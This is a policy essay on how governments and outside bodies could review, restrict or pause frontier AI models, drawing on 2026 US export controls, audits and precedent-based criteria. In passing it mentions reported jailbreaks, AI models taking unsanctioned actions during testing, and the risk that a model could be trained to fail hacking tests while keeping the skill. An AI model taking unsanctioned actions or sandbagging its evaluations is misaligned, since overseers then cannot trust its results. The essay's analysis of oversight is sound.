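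President Trump built on this with an executive order on 2 June 2026. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* describes its two main parts. Agencies must develop classified tests of cyber capability and decide what result makes a model a "covered frontier model". They must also design a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners, whom the government helps choose. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* reports that an earlier draft allowed 90 days.

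The order expressly creates no licensing requirement. Just Security, a law and policy journal, points out that the president could not lawfully have imposed one without statutory authority. The definition is also narrow. If agencies apply it as written, it would not cover a model that is dangerous only in biology.

The arrangement soon looked less voluntary. On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would first release GPT-5.6 only to a limited group that the government had vetted. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that the company objected to this process as a long-term default. Critics at both the liberal Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, and the centre-right Foundation for American Innovation, in *What Should Be Done* (2026), describe the arrangement as de facto licensing.

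The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, notes that outsiders don't know which models it covers, who may read it, or whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does stop such sharing, British and European testers could lose early access to the American models they most need to examine.

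### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June, ten days after the president signed the order, the Commerce Department went much further. Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any export or transfer of its Mythos and Fable models. The requirement applied to access by any foreign person, including Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone, as Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day.

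The government did not publish a finding. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, written in the first days after the letter, says officials had not released the order, the reason for it or its legal basis. Anthropic said officials were worried about reported jailbreaks, but it called the weaknesses minor and said other models shared them. Reuters described a broader concern in Washington that military intelligence services in China, Russia and elsewhere could misuse advanced models.

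These two explanations call for different responses. A rule based on nationality would be a poor remedy for weak safeguards, because a jailbreak works equally well for an American. Such a rule better fits a concern about foreign intelligence services, though a capable service might well find an American account to use. Neither explanation is a finding that the models had crossed a particular capability threshold.

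The criteria were no clearer, since agencies had not yet set the threshold that the executive order called for. According to Just Security, the most likely legal basis is a 2018 export control law that lets the department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for activities that may involve weapons of mass destruction. Officials have often used such letters to block sales of chips to particular Chinese customers. Using one to control who may use an AI model was unprecedented, according to Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026). Other agencies did not formally review the decision. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee that no such review was required.

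The government had at least one milder option, because it used one later. In late June it authorised Anthropic to release the models to specific trusted partners, and it asked OpenAI for a similar limit on GPT-5.6 instead of a shutdown. Officials could also have given Anthropic a few days to block the reported jailbreaks. The order may have slowed that work by cutting off the company's foreign engineers.

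The first response was not necessarily excessive. If officials had evidence that a hostile service was already exploiting the models, an immediate cutoff could have been necessary, at least until they understood the problem. The cutoff was also reversible and lasted less than three weeks. But a government that acts first on secret evidence should be able to say afterwards what kind of danger it found and what ended it. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that the controls ended after Anthropic added safeguards. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* adds that it was not immediately clear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials. Other developers therefore learned that the government could shut down a model without learning what they could do to prevent a shutdown.

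The department may have had few better legal tools. Just Security argues that private orders to single companies may be the government's only option unless it considers broader safety rules. If so, the lack of a graduated framework made a drastic response more likely.

### The British institute and the Illinois audits

The UK's AI Security Institute, a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, has technical staff and access to leading models but no power to stop a release. Companies let it test their models by agreement. Such testing can produce important evidence, as it did when the institute recorded unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models, but the two companies decided for themselves how to respond.

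In November 2026 the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth: AI safety and security*, which addresses both the evidence that developers should provide before release and a power to stop a release. Each is much weaker without the other. An agency that can stop a model but sees no evidence in advance will usually act only after the public has the model, which is too late if the developer has published the weights. The institute currently has evidence but no power to stop a release.

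From 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo independent audits every year. These audits give outsiders a right to inspect developers' work, but an annual audit is too slow for deciding whether a particular model should go on sale.

Auditors are better placed to check whether a company followed its own procedures throughout the year. They could look for test results that never reached the review body, or safeguards that were switched off for months without anyone noticing. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that constraints on AI development can take forms that outsiders can verify and audit. Whether a company's commitments can be audited depends on how they are worded. An auditor can check whether monitoring covered every use of a model, but can't do much with a promise to resume training when the company feels "confident".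 It also matters who hires the auditor, as it does with reviewers that companies choose themselves.

### Who should be able to order a pause

On 30 November, Amodei suggested that a federal body should decide when a pause is warranted. CyberScoop reports that he named the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which would need new legislation to do this. Judging by its name, this appears to be the Commerce Department's existing testing centre or a successor to it. He was open to limiting the computing power that companies use for AI research, but preferred blocking the training and release of new models until matching safeguards exist, because this would give companies a reason to develop safer technology.

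This would give the power to order a pause to people who can run the tests, which seems better than the arrangement in June. Congress would still have to define when a pause is warranted. Otherwise, the centre would face the same complaints as Lutnick's letter, however good its scientists were.

*UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bengio went further in September, when he called at the Council for frontier AI to be licensed. Licensing keeps a model off the market until officials approve it, whereas a power to pause lets it go on sale unless they object. The difference matters most when the agency is slow or undecided, because delay blocks the model under licensing but lets it through under a power to pause.

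Under American merger law, companies planning a large merger must notify the government and normally wait 30 days, after which they can go ahead unless officials act. A similar rule for AI would guarantee time for testing without letting an agency block a model by doing nothing. Thirty days might be too short to get a clear result, so the law could allow one extension, with written reasons, for models whose tests are inconclusive.

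### Early-warning channels

All these powers depend on governments learning of a dangerous capability in time. In *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), O'Brien and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) proposed that developers and other testers send evidence of such capabilities to a central coordinator. The coordinator would assess the reports and pass the important ones to agencies and companies that could analyse the danger or defend against it. Reporting could be voluntary, mandatory or a mixture of the two.

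Such a channel would be useful even if the government could not stop a release. When Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system, the makers of that software most needed to know. They could start repairs without waiting for anyone to settle whether Astra was High or Critical. For a biological capability, the coordinator might alert health agencies or companies that sell synthetic DNA. It would have to rank reports by severity, how soon harm could follow, and whether a defender could use the warning.

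The June executive order creates a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, which could do part of this job. But it deals with the flaws themselves, not with reports that a new model can find thousands more. LawAI, a legal research institute, calls for mandatory incident reporting, powers to investigate, and clear plans for a government response. That would close another gap, but incident reports come only after something has gone wrong.

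Deciding when a company has to report is harder. IAPS's *Responsible Scaling*, a review of Anthropic's original policy, suggests that companies should alert agencies when a risk reaches a set threshold, and that a government or industry body should standardise the thresholds. It surveys the maximum annual chance that other industries tolerate of an accident killing at least 1,000 people, which ranges from one in 10,000 to one in 10 billion. These limits differ by a factor of a million, so choosing one is mostly a judgment about what society should accept, and there is no good reason to leave that to the company creating the risk. Nobody can estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe precisely enough to apply the stricter limits, so in practice the duty to report would have to depend on capabilities.

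A government may also be unprepared for a warning. Mengesha and colleagues argue that states should know who will act, and with what authority, well before a model crosses a threshold. They point out that the UK's national risk assessment leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away or less likely than one in 100,000 a year. It would exclude a risk of one in 200,000 a year, even though that is far above the stricter limits in the IAPS survey.

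Few countries seem prepared. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) assessed 24 countries from public information up to the end of August and found that fewer than 30 percent, or at most seven, had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Dangerous models also cross borders. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), Finland and Norway lead an initiative for an international body to monitor AI safety, with the signatures of 20 other countries and the backing of the EU.

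### The case for outside authority, and four objections

The main argument for giving outsiders power is that companies bear little of the harm from their own mistakes, whereas an outside authority can take all of that harm into account. Such an authority can also impose the same limit on every company, which removes the excuse that a rival would have gone ahead anyway.

Officials have the opposite bias. They take the blame for an attack but don't lose money when a useful model stays off the market. In the earlier worked example on choosing responses, an agency that counted only a fifth of the losses from restrictions would restrict access at a 2 percent chance of danger instead of 10, and order a pause at 12 percent instead of 60. RANE warns that the recent American restrictions could slow innovation and help Chinese competitors. An authority should therefore have to state the losses its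 decision would cause along with the danger, and someone should be able to challenge its figures.

Governments will often rely on classified tests and trade secrets, so the public may be unable to tell whether a decision is sound. Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, called the June arrangements an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" in remarks to Politico quoted by PYMNTS. Some secrecy is unavoidable, since publishing a working jailbreak would help attackers. But an agency can withhold the method and still publish the type of danger, how sure it is, the rule it applied and what would end the restriction. Judges or legislators with security clearance can examine the rest. The Commerce Department published none of those four things when it acted, and there is no obvious reason all of them had to be secret.

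A government could use its power to stop a model to punish a company it dislikes or help one it favours. The Department of War had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in February, and Just Security reports speculation that the June letter was part of a campaign against the company. The pressure on OpenAI two weeks later is some evidence against this, although OpenAI was treated more gently. Public evidence doesn't settle the matter. Written criteria for all developers, quick appeals and automatic expiry dates for emergency orders would make such abuse harder, but only if courts or legislators enforce them. Where they don't, this risk is a good reason to limit how long and how broadly any one official can stop a model.

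Expert review can be slow to start. Applications for the EU panel closed on 14 September 2025, and the Commission announced the members more than eight months later (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, 2026). They first met in person in November. Leading companies released several generations of models in that time. Khan also complained that the US administration had not hired the experts it needed. Much of this delay comes from setting up a body, and a panel that already has members, clearances and access to models can work faster. The law can also separate urgent decisions from difficult ones. For example, a small technical team could order a two-week restriction, which the full panel would then have to confirm or let lapse.

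Outside reviewers may be too close to the industry they review. The people who understand frontier models best have often worked for the companies that make them, or hope to, and an institute that depends on voluntary access may hesitate to embarrass the companies that grant it. The EU's rules on contracts and published interests deal mainly with current ties, but a ban on everyone with past ties would exclude many of the people best able to spot a weak test. A legal right of access helps more, because a company can't then punish a critical reviewer by withholding its next model. The EU had no such right when Anthropic launched Mythos in April 2026. According to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*, the Commission confirmed only on 1 June that it had reached an agreement for access to the model.

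## How individual rulings can become general criteria

In its June letter to Anthropic, the Commerce Department decided what would happen to two models but gave other developers no rule to follow. A ruling with published reasons shows developers how reviewers are likely to treat similar models. After enough rulings, reviewers can write a general criterion and use it to decide later cases without a fresh debate.

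### Rules and standards

Lawyers distinguish between rules, whose content is set before anyone acts, like a speed limit of 100 kilometres an hour, and standards, whose content is decided case by case, like a duty to drive at a reasonable speed. For AI models, "Restrict any model that completes the 32-step network attack in half its attempts" is a rule, while "Restrict any model that would be unreasonably dangerous in the hands of hackers" is a standard.

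Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, analyses the choice in terms of cost. Rules usually cost more to create, because someone has to work out the right answers in advance. Standards cost more to use, because people have to guess what a standard requires of them and a judge has to work it out again in each case. Rules therefore pay when similar cases recur, and standards when cases are few and varied. A rule is cheaper overall once the number of cases exceeds

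(extra cost of writing the rule) / (saving per case)

Suppose a review body needs 120 expert days to write a criterion and 2 days to apply it to a model, while a standard takes 10 days to write and 24 days to apply. The criterion takes 110 more days to write but saves 22 days per model, so the body recovers the extra time after five models. If half of new models do not fit the criterion, the body spends 2 days on each of those finding this out and then 24 on a full review. The average saving falls to 10 days per model, and recovering the extra time takes eleven models.

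Kaplow also points out that people are more likely to comply with a rule they can easily look up than with a standard whose content is settled only after they have acted. This matters a lot for AI because good safeguards take months to build. A company that knows in spring what a certain ability will require can have its classifiers ready when the model is finished in autumn.

Kaplow treats how detailed a law is as a separate question from when its content is decided, so a rule need not be crude. It can have exceptions and several conditions, which reduce the number of harmless models it catches and dangerous ones it misses. Standards have a further weakness when a company knows its own costs better than the reviewers do, because the company can exaggerate the burden of a safeguard each time the reviewers consider it.

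Anthropic wrote the rules in its first policy before it had any cases to apply them to, and its review of the first year describes the problems this caused. Staff finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline because they were improving their elicitation. They also replaced the placeholder tasks that the policy named for testing autonomy, although on one reading they should have amended the policy first. Anthropic concluded that the three-month schedule had led staff to put the frequency of tests ahead of their quality, and extended the interval to six months.

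Version 3 moved a long way towards standards. Mowshowitz calls flexibility its fundamental design principle. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold, but hopes its recommendations for the industry will "become increasingly specific over time".

Starting with standards makes sense while the cases are unfamiliar, because a rule written too early will probably be wrong. A review body can then write rules for the questions that keep recurring and leave the rest to judgment, provided it records its decisions in a form that later reviewers can use.

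### Agreeing on a result but not on a theory

Members of a review body may never agree on how much risk society should accept. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in his 1995 article *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* that courts mostly avoid a similar difficulty because judges who disagree about first principles can often agree on the result of a case and a fairly modest reason for it.

Suppose a model can find unknown flaws in a widely used browser. One member of the body wants to restrict access because the expected losses outweigh the benefits. Another thinks that a company has no right to expose strangers to such a danger, whatever the benefits. Both can sign a ruling that restricts the model because the browser's makers have not had time to repair the flaws. The next panel can use this ruling even though it doesn't resolve the members' disagreement over principle.

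The dispute will return when the two views lead to different rulings, for example if the same model is also very good at finding cures. Earlier narrow rulings, however many, cannot settle that case. Members should decide it as narrowly as they can and say where they disagreed, so that nobody later treats their compromise as an agreed principle.

### From rulings to a criterion

A body can turn its rulings into a criterion in six steps:

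1. Record the facts, the result and the reasons for every case in the same form.
2. Separate the reason that decided the case from side remarks.
3. Compare the cases, looking especially for pairs with similar facts and different results.
4. Draft a criterion that accounts for the results.
5. Test the draft on past cases and on invented ones.
6. Publish it with its reasons and a date for review.

A record for an invented model, which will serve as Ruling A below, might look like this:

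| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Capability | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in well-maintained software without human help |
| Confidence | High, after repeated tests with full elicitation |
| Reach | Planned sale to business customers, but not to the general public |
| Safeguards | Good filters, which testers got past only with sustained effort |
| Result | Restricted access |
| Deciding reason | Customers could exploit flaws before software makers had a chance to repair them |
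| Side remark | A consumer version would probably need a longer delay |
| Grounds for reopening | Software makers have repaired the flaws, or the filters have improved |

The side remark should not bind anyone, because no consumer version was under review and nobody had a reason to examine the question closely. Such remarks are harder to distinguish from the deciding reason when a ruling gives several reasons. In the 1890s, the American law professor Eugene Wambaugh proposed reversing a proposition and asking whether the court could still have reached the same result. If it could, the proposition did not decide the case. This test fails when two reasons would each have been enough, because reversing either one leaves the result unchanged. A body can avoid this problem by saying that each reason was sufficient.

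Comparing cases shows which facts matter. If two models have the same abilities and filters, and the body restricts only the one with published weights, the published weights probably explain the difference. It is much harder to tell which facts mattered when two models differ in ten ways.

Many criteria will fit a handful of rulings, so a good fit to past cases is weak evidence that a criterion is right. For a harder test, the body can describe models that do not exist yet, ask members what response each would need, and check whether the draft criterion gives the same answer. It can also ask two groups who don't know the original results to apply the draft to old records. If the two groups disagree, the wording is unclear.

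### What one ruling implies for the next

The philosopher John Horty has developed formal models of how past cases constrain later ones. In the simplest model, a case at least as strong as a decided case on every factor must get at least the same result, and a case no stronger on any factor must get no more than that result.

Suppose the body gives each model three scores from 0 to 3. The first is for capability, the second for reach (how many people can use the model), and the third for the weakness of its safeguards. Higher scores always favour a stronger response. The responses run from ordinary release through release with monitoring and restricted access to a pause. The body has made two rulings:

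- Ruling A: a model with scores (3, 2, 1) gets restricted access.
- Ruling B: a model with scores (1, 3, 1) goes on release with monitoring.

Three new models arrive.

| New model | Compared with A (3, 2, 1) | Compared with B (1, 3, 1) | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3, 1) | At least as strong on every score | At least as strong on every score | At least restricted access |
| (1, 2, 0) | No stronger on any score | No stronger on any score | No more than monitoring |
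| (2, 3, 1) | Less capable but wider reach | At least as strong on every score | At least monitoring, but otherwise open |

The model with scores (2, 3, 1) goes to the body, because staff can't tell from Ruling A whether the model's wider reach makes up for its lower capability. Staff can handle the other two within the rulings' limits.

The two rulings limit the response in 38 of the 64 possible combinations of scores, but they dictate an exact response only in the two combinations already decided. Removing the choice entirely would take many more rulings.

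Suppose the body restricts access to the third model and calls this Ruling C. It can now draft a criterion that restricts access if capability and reach add up to at least 5 and the safeguards score is at least 1. This covers exactly the nine combinations for which Rulings A and C already require at least restricted access. So the criterion doesn't go beyond what the body has decided, and it is easier to apply than a file of old cases.

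The criterion leaves out security. For example, a hypothetical model with scores (3, 1, 3) is highly capable and almost unprotected, but only a small group can use it. Its capability and reach add up to 4, so the criterion requires nothing. Members who worry about theft would find that unacceptable, and they should add a condition for highly capable models with weak security before publishing the criterion.

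In a stronger version of Horty's model, the stated reason for a decision matters as well as the result. Suppose a body restricts an AI model that finds unknown flaws, costs little to run and has poorly protected weights, even though restriction will hamper defenders. The body's stated reason is the AI model's ability to find flaws. The next AI model also finds unknown flaws, and restricting it would hamper defenders just as much, but it is expensive to run and its weights are well protected. Under the simple version, the body may decide either way, because the case for restriction is weaker on two factors. Under the stronger version, it must restrict the second AI model, because it has already ranked the ability to find flaws above the burden on defenders. It could still decide differently if the new case included a consideration against restriction that the first one lacked. A body can bind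 itself less by stating a narrower reason.

Both versions assume that each factor always counts in the same direction. Reach may not, since wider access to a hacking model helps attackers but can also help more defenders repair their systems. The body would need to score access by vetted defenders separately from access by everyone else. People will also argue over the scores, because a company that gets its capability score lowered from 3 to 2 may escape Ruling A without challenging it. This is a reason to have someone outside the company assign the scores.

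### From case review to exemptions in genetic engineering

A standing committee at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) has already gone through much of this process. NIH created the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee in 1974 to advise on experiments that combine DNA from different organisms. NIH's first guidelines, issued in 1976, banned some experiments and required specified levels of containment for others. The committee advised on requests for exceptions, new host organisms, and how to classify experiments that the guidelines did not cover.

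As experience grew and the feared accidents did not happen, NIH replaced many individual decisions with rules for categories of experiment. A 1978 revision exempted several classes of experiment, and by the early 1980s NIH had also exempted most work with *E. coli* K-12, a laboratory strain that survives poorly in the human gut. Committees at universities and research institutes applied the categories, so the national committee could concentrate on unfamiliar work. In 1982 the national committee rejected a proposal to make the guidelines entirely voluntary, which kept less familiar experiments under its control.

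Human gene therapy then brought more unfamiliar cases. In 1985 the committee published *Points to Consider*, a list of questions that researchers had to answer when they proposed a trial. Applicants could learn from it what evidence to bring, but not which trials would pass. The committee approved the first treatment trial in 1990. In 1997 NIH stopped requiring the committee's approval for each trial but kept public discussion of novel ones. In 2019 it ended the committee's review of individual trials.

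Exemptions work only if people report what goes wrong afterwards. After Jesse Gelsinger died in a gene therapy trial in 1999, NIH looked into similar trials and found that researchers had promptly reported only 39 of 691 serious adverse events to it. The committee had reviewed Gelsinger's trial in 1995, so his death is not evidence that ending case review was a mistake. But missing reports can make a category look safer than it is, and a body that exempts a class of AI models would have the same problem if developers did not report incidents.

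The comparison with AI is also weaker because a new AI model may be able to do things that no earlier model could. The K-12 strain of 1981 was essentially the strain of 1976, and thousands of laboratories had used it in the meantime. An AI body might do better to exempt familiar arrangements, such as a particular kind of monitored access for models below a stated capability. Experience with an arrangement can accumulate even while the models change, though each new model must still be shown to be below the limit.

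### Binding decisions and optional advice at Meta

Meta's Oversight Board combines rulings on single cases with advice on general policy. Meta created the Board to review its decisions to remove or keep posts on Facebook and Instagram, and the Board issued its first rulings in January 2021. Under the Board's charter, Meta must carry out a ruling on a post unless doing so could break the law. Meta must respond publicly to the Board's policy recommendations but may reject them. The charter describes earlier rulings as highly persuasive in similar cases, and commits Meta to applying each ruling to identical posts in a similar context where feasible.

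One ruling led directly to a graduated scale. In May 2021 the Board upheld the suspension of Donald Trump's accounts after the attack on the US Capitol, but objected that it was indefinite, a penalty the company's rules did not include. It gave the company six months to choose a penalty that fitted its rules. In June the company set the suspension at two years and published a scale of penalties for public figures during civil unrest, ranging from one month to two years.

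The Board decides a few dozen cases a year out of a huge number of appeals, and it favours those that raise wider questions. An AI review body could set similar priorities, although it can't ignore a dangerous model just because the case raises no wider questions. It could write short rulings for routine cases and give its most detailed reasoning on problems that are likely to recur.

The company still controls the underlying rules, and a precedent about a policy has little force once the company changes that policy. In January 2025, for example, Meta substantially rewrote its policy on hateful conduct, and in April the Board criticised it for announcing the changes hastily. For dangerous capabilities, it would be safer to reverse the default, so that the body's proposed criterion takes effect after, say, 60 days unless the company publishes reasons for rejecting it and an outside authority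 accepts them.

### Anthropic's changing thresholds

Anthropic has revised its thresholds without a body of rulings to draw on. The change log in its policy and its page of updates give reasons for most of the changes:

| Date | Change | Stated reason or occasion |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | New threshold for AI that can significantly advance AI development | Progress might outpace the company's ability to evaluate risks |
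| March 2025 | Split that threshold into automating entry-level research and dramatically accelerating progress | To clarify which safeguards each would need |
| March 2025 | New threshold for substantial help to the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states | To clarify when protections beyond the existing ones would be necessary |
| April 2026 | Specified that "doubling" refers to the pace of AI progress, not to researchers' productivity | Readers had noticed that the text allowed both meanings |
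| May 2026 | Replaced significant help with new biological and chemical weapons by substitution for scarce experts | To follow the threat more closely |
| July 2026 | Excluded AI that only offsets a slowdown from other causes | The question had come up in discussion |

The two meanings of "doubling" could have produced opposite findings. Suppose AI tools make researchers twice as productive, but progress speeds up by only 40 percent because researchers still have to wait for chips to run experiments. The company has crossed the threshold if "doubling" refers to productivity, but is well short of it if the word refers to the rate of progress. Outside readers found this problem within six weeks of the February rewrite.

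Anthropic made the July change in response to a hypothetical case in which a slowdown from other causes and a speedup from AI keep cancelling each other out. It wants the threshold to mark the start of AI rapidly improving itself. The change is a sensible response to the kind of invented case that the fifth step calls for, and Anthropic could have tried more such cases before publishing the threshold.

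All three changes in 2026 ruled out readings under which a model would have crossed a threshold sooner. In the biology case, the company later reported that its models might meet the old wording but did not meet the new one. Mowshowitz considers expert substitution a reasonable main scenario but worries about ignoring other routes to a new weapon. He also accepts that rules sometimes have to loosen, because a company that could never relax a rule would be afraid to make a strict one. But he wants a much higher bar for changes, especially when a case is pending.

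Anthropic's conduct in November is evidence against the suspicion that it moves a threshold whenever a model gets close. It declared the automated research threshold met when it could have looked for another ambiguity. Version 3.4 of its policy was still current when the company updated its policy page on 2 December, so it had not reworded the threshold in the three weeks after the declaration.

Two procedural rules would make such changes easier to trust. The company should decide a pending case under the old wording, even if it applies the new wording to the next one. It should also list the past models that each change would reclassify. Anthropic already publishes marked-up copies that show which words have changed, but a reader can't tell from these whether a model's classification has changed.

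The November finding would be hard to use as a precedent because it rests partly on forecasts. The policy allows this because its threshold covers a doubling that the company will "observe or expect". Zinner notes that one day earlier, the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 had said that Anthropic did not think the model met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. The two statements can both be true because the system card was about a model, while the finding was about the direction of the company's research. A later reviewer would need to know how much acceleration Anthropic expected and when, but the filing gives neither.

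A criterion that requires measured results may trigger too late, which is a good reason to allow findings based on forecasts. Zinner quotes an acknowledgement in an earlier version of the filing that Anthropic had "in the past not identified" a significant acceleration until after it had happened. A ruling based on a forecast should record the forecast, so that reviewers can check it a year later and give less weight to the method if the forecast was wrong.

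### Objections to relying on precedent

A single company may have too few cases to build general criteria on, because it releases only a handful of major models a year and several of them may raise no difficult question. Pooling findings across companies would provide more cases. If five companies each had four models assessed for three dangers, they would produce 60 findings a year, far more than the eleven cases needed in the cost example. But the companies would have to record their findings in the same form and run comparable tests, which they don't do now. Until they do, a single company's ruling body should expect to rely mainly on standards, with rules for a few recurring matters such as when to repeat a test.

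Secret facts are a more serious difficulty. A precedent constrains later decisions only if people can tell what was decided and on what facts, yet Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence in METR's October assessment. Publishing scores would partly solve this. In the worked example, anyone who knows that Ruling A concerned a model with scores (3, 2, 1) can apply the ruling without learning how the attack worked. Outsiders still can't check whether 3 was the right score, so the full record should be open to reviewers at other companies' bodies or at a government institute. A government institute is the more realistic choice because competitors would resist sharing such records with each other.

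Models may change faster than rulings accumulate. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. A criterion tied to one benchmark becomes useless once every new model scores near the top. Anthropic gave a similar reason for dropping its fixed tests in 2024, saying that its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve each one in advance.

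A criterion can last longer if it describes what a model can do in the world, such as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in a well-maintained browser, though this takes more judgment to apply than a score. The body could keep the description stable and list the currently accepted tests in an appendix that staff can update quickly. The NIH guidelines for genetic engineering use appendices in much this way to list exempt experiments and classify organisms by risk. Someone must check that changes to the appendix don't also change the threshold, because an easier or harder test can do that even if the main text stays the same.

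Early mistakes may also persist in later decisions. Anthropic's first Risk Report, in February 2026, rated the risk from its models as very low. The Next Web reports that the company later corrected the rating to low because it had not considered the platforms on which contractors give feedback on its models. If other decisions had relied on the original rating, the company would have had to find and reconsider them too.

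Errors of fact and errors of judgment affect later cases differently. Suppose poor elicitation led the body to give the model in Ruling B a capability score of 1 when the true score was 3. The body was wrong to release that model with only monitoring, but the ruling may still be a good guide to models that really do score 1. The body should reopen the case rather than just correct the score, because with the corrected score Ruling B would permit the release of a model with scores (3, 3, 1), which conflicts with Ruling A. If the facts were right but monitoring was too weak a response, the ruling is a bad guide to later cases. It wrongly limits the response to monitoring for 16 of the 64 combinations, those that don't exceed (1, 3, 1) on any score.

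If rulings set maximum responses, one that is mistakenly lenient can cause a lot of damage by limiting the response to later cases. A cautious body could treat its rulings as binding minimums but allow itself to exceed a maximum if it gives written reasons. Developers would lose some predictability, but that seems acceptable while knowledge of the dangers is so limited. The body can make the maximums firmer as cases accumulate. It should also be able to overrule an old decision openly, listing the later rulings that relied on it.

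A definition can persist beyond the body that wrote it. Williams and Freund note that company frameworks have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Once legislators have copied a definition, its original author can no longer correct it alone. This is a good reason for laws to refer to criteria that a named body must review on a fixed date, rather than copy the wording into the statute.

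Finally, developers may tune their models to the criteria. Mowshowitz makes a similar point about Anthropic's alignment tests, arguing that a company that knows what it will measure is likely to optimize for the measurement. The criteria are meant to encourage some tuning, such as improving filters to lower a safeguards score from 2 to 1, which makes the public safer if the filters hold up against real attackers. But a company could also train a model to fail the accepted hacking tests while leaving its hacking skills intact, which would lower its score without reducing the danger.

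A body can publish a criterion and still make it harder for developers to fit their models to the tests by keeping some of the tests secret and replacing them regularly. It can also check whether models' scores cluster just below a threshold. If they do on the public tests but not on the secret ones, developers are probably fitting their models to the public tests. The body should then base its rulings on the secret results and reopen earlier cases that relied on public scores.

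## What standing scientific advisory bodies in other fields show

No AI review body has ruled on enough cases to show whether this kind of review works. Committees that advise governments on drugs, vaccines, nuclear reactors, epidemics and dangerous research have done similar work for decades. The five committees in the table advise on particular cases, and an official then decides.

| Body | What brings a case to it | What it issues | Does it bind? | What the public sees | How often officials follow it |
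|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) | A government request | Recommendations | No | Written findings and vote counts | Both times in the bird flu case |
| World Health Organization (WHO) emergency committees | The Director-General convenes one for an outbreak | Advice on declaring an emergency and on what countries should do | No | A statement after each meeting | Almost always, though not over mpox in 2022 |
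| US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advisory committees | Usually a choice by the FDA's own reviewers | Votes on questions the FDA sets | No | Open meetings and votes | 78 or 88 percent of the time, depending on the study |
| US Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) | Licence applications and safety standards, by law | Letters to the regulator | No | The letters and many transcripts | No comparable figure |
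| US Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) | New vaccines or evidence, at regular meetings | Recommendations on who should get a vaccine | Partly, because insurance coverage depends on them | Open meetings and votes | By long practice, until 2025 |

WHO's emergency committees are only partly permanent. The rules and the roster of experts stay in place, but the Director-General picks members from the roster for each outbreak. Members of the other four advisory bodies serve fixed terms and review one case after another.

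### Why the IPCC is a weaker model

People who want an international body for AI often point to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has summarised climate research since 1988. Each full assessment takes five to seven years, and governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line. In August 2025, the UN General Assembly set up a similar body for AI, a 40-member scientific panel that reports annually on the evidence without prescribing policy. The *International AI Safety Report* serves much the same purpose.

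A body modeled on the IPCC may earn governments' trust on general knowledge about AI, since AI, like climate change, is a technical subject on which they need advice they can trust. But the IPCC never has to decide quickly what happens to a particular power station. It can report a range of estimates, whereas a reviewer with a "cannot rule out" finding on a finished model has to recommend something, and the recommendation will cost somebody money. There is also no list of IPCC rulings that officials followed or rejected, so its record can't show how a body responds when a powerful party wants a different answer.

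A body that summarises evidence could still help one that judges individual cases. For example, it could settle which tests have predicted real help to novices, or what attackers can already do without the newest models, so that reviewers would not have to argue about those points again for every model.

### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two research teams altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin led one team, and Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam led the other. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections, but it did not spread easily from person to person. The teams submitted their papers to *Nature* and *Science*, and the US government, which had funded the work, asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity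 (NSABB) to review them.

In December 2011 the board advised the journals to leave out the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The advice was not binding, but NIH agreed with it and both journals delayed publication, according to CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies*. The board met again on 29 and 30 March 2012 to consider revised manuscripts. It voted unanimously in favour of publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 in favour of publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after further revision, according to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012). The NIH director and the health secretary accepted the recommendations in April, and the papers appeared in May and June.

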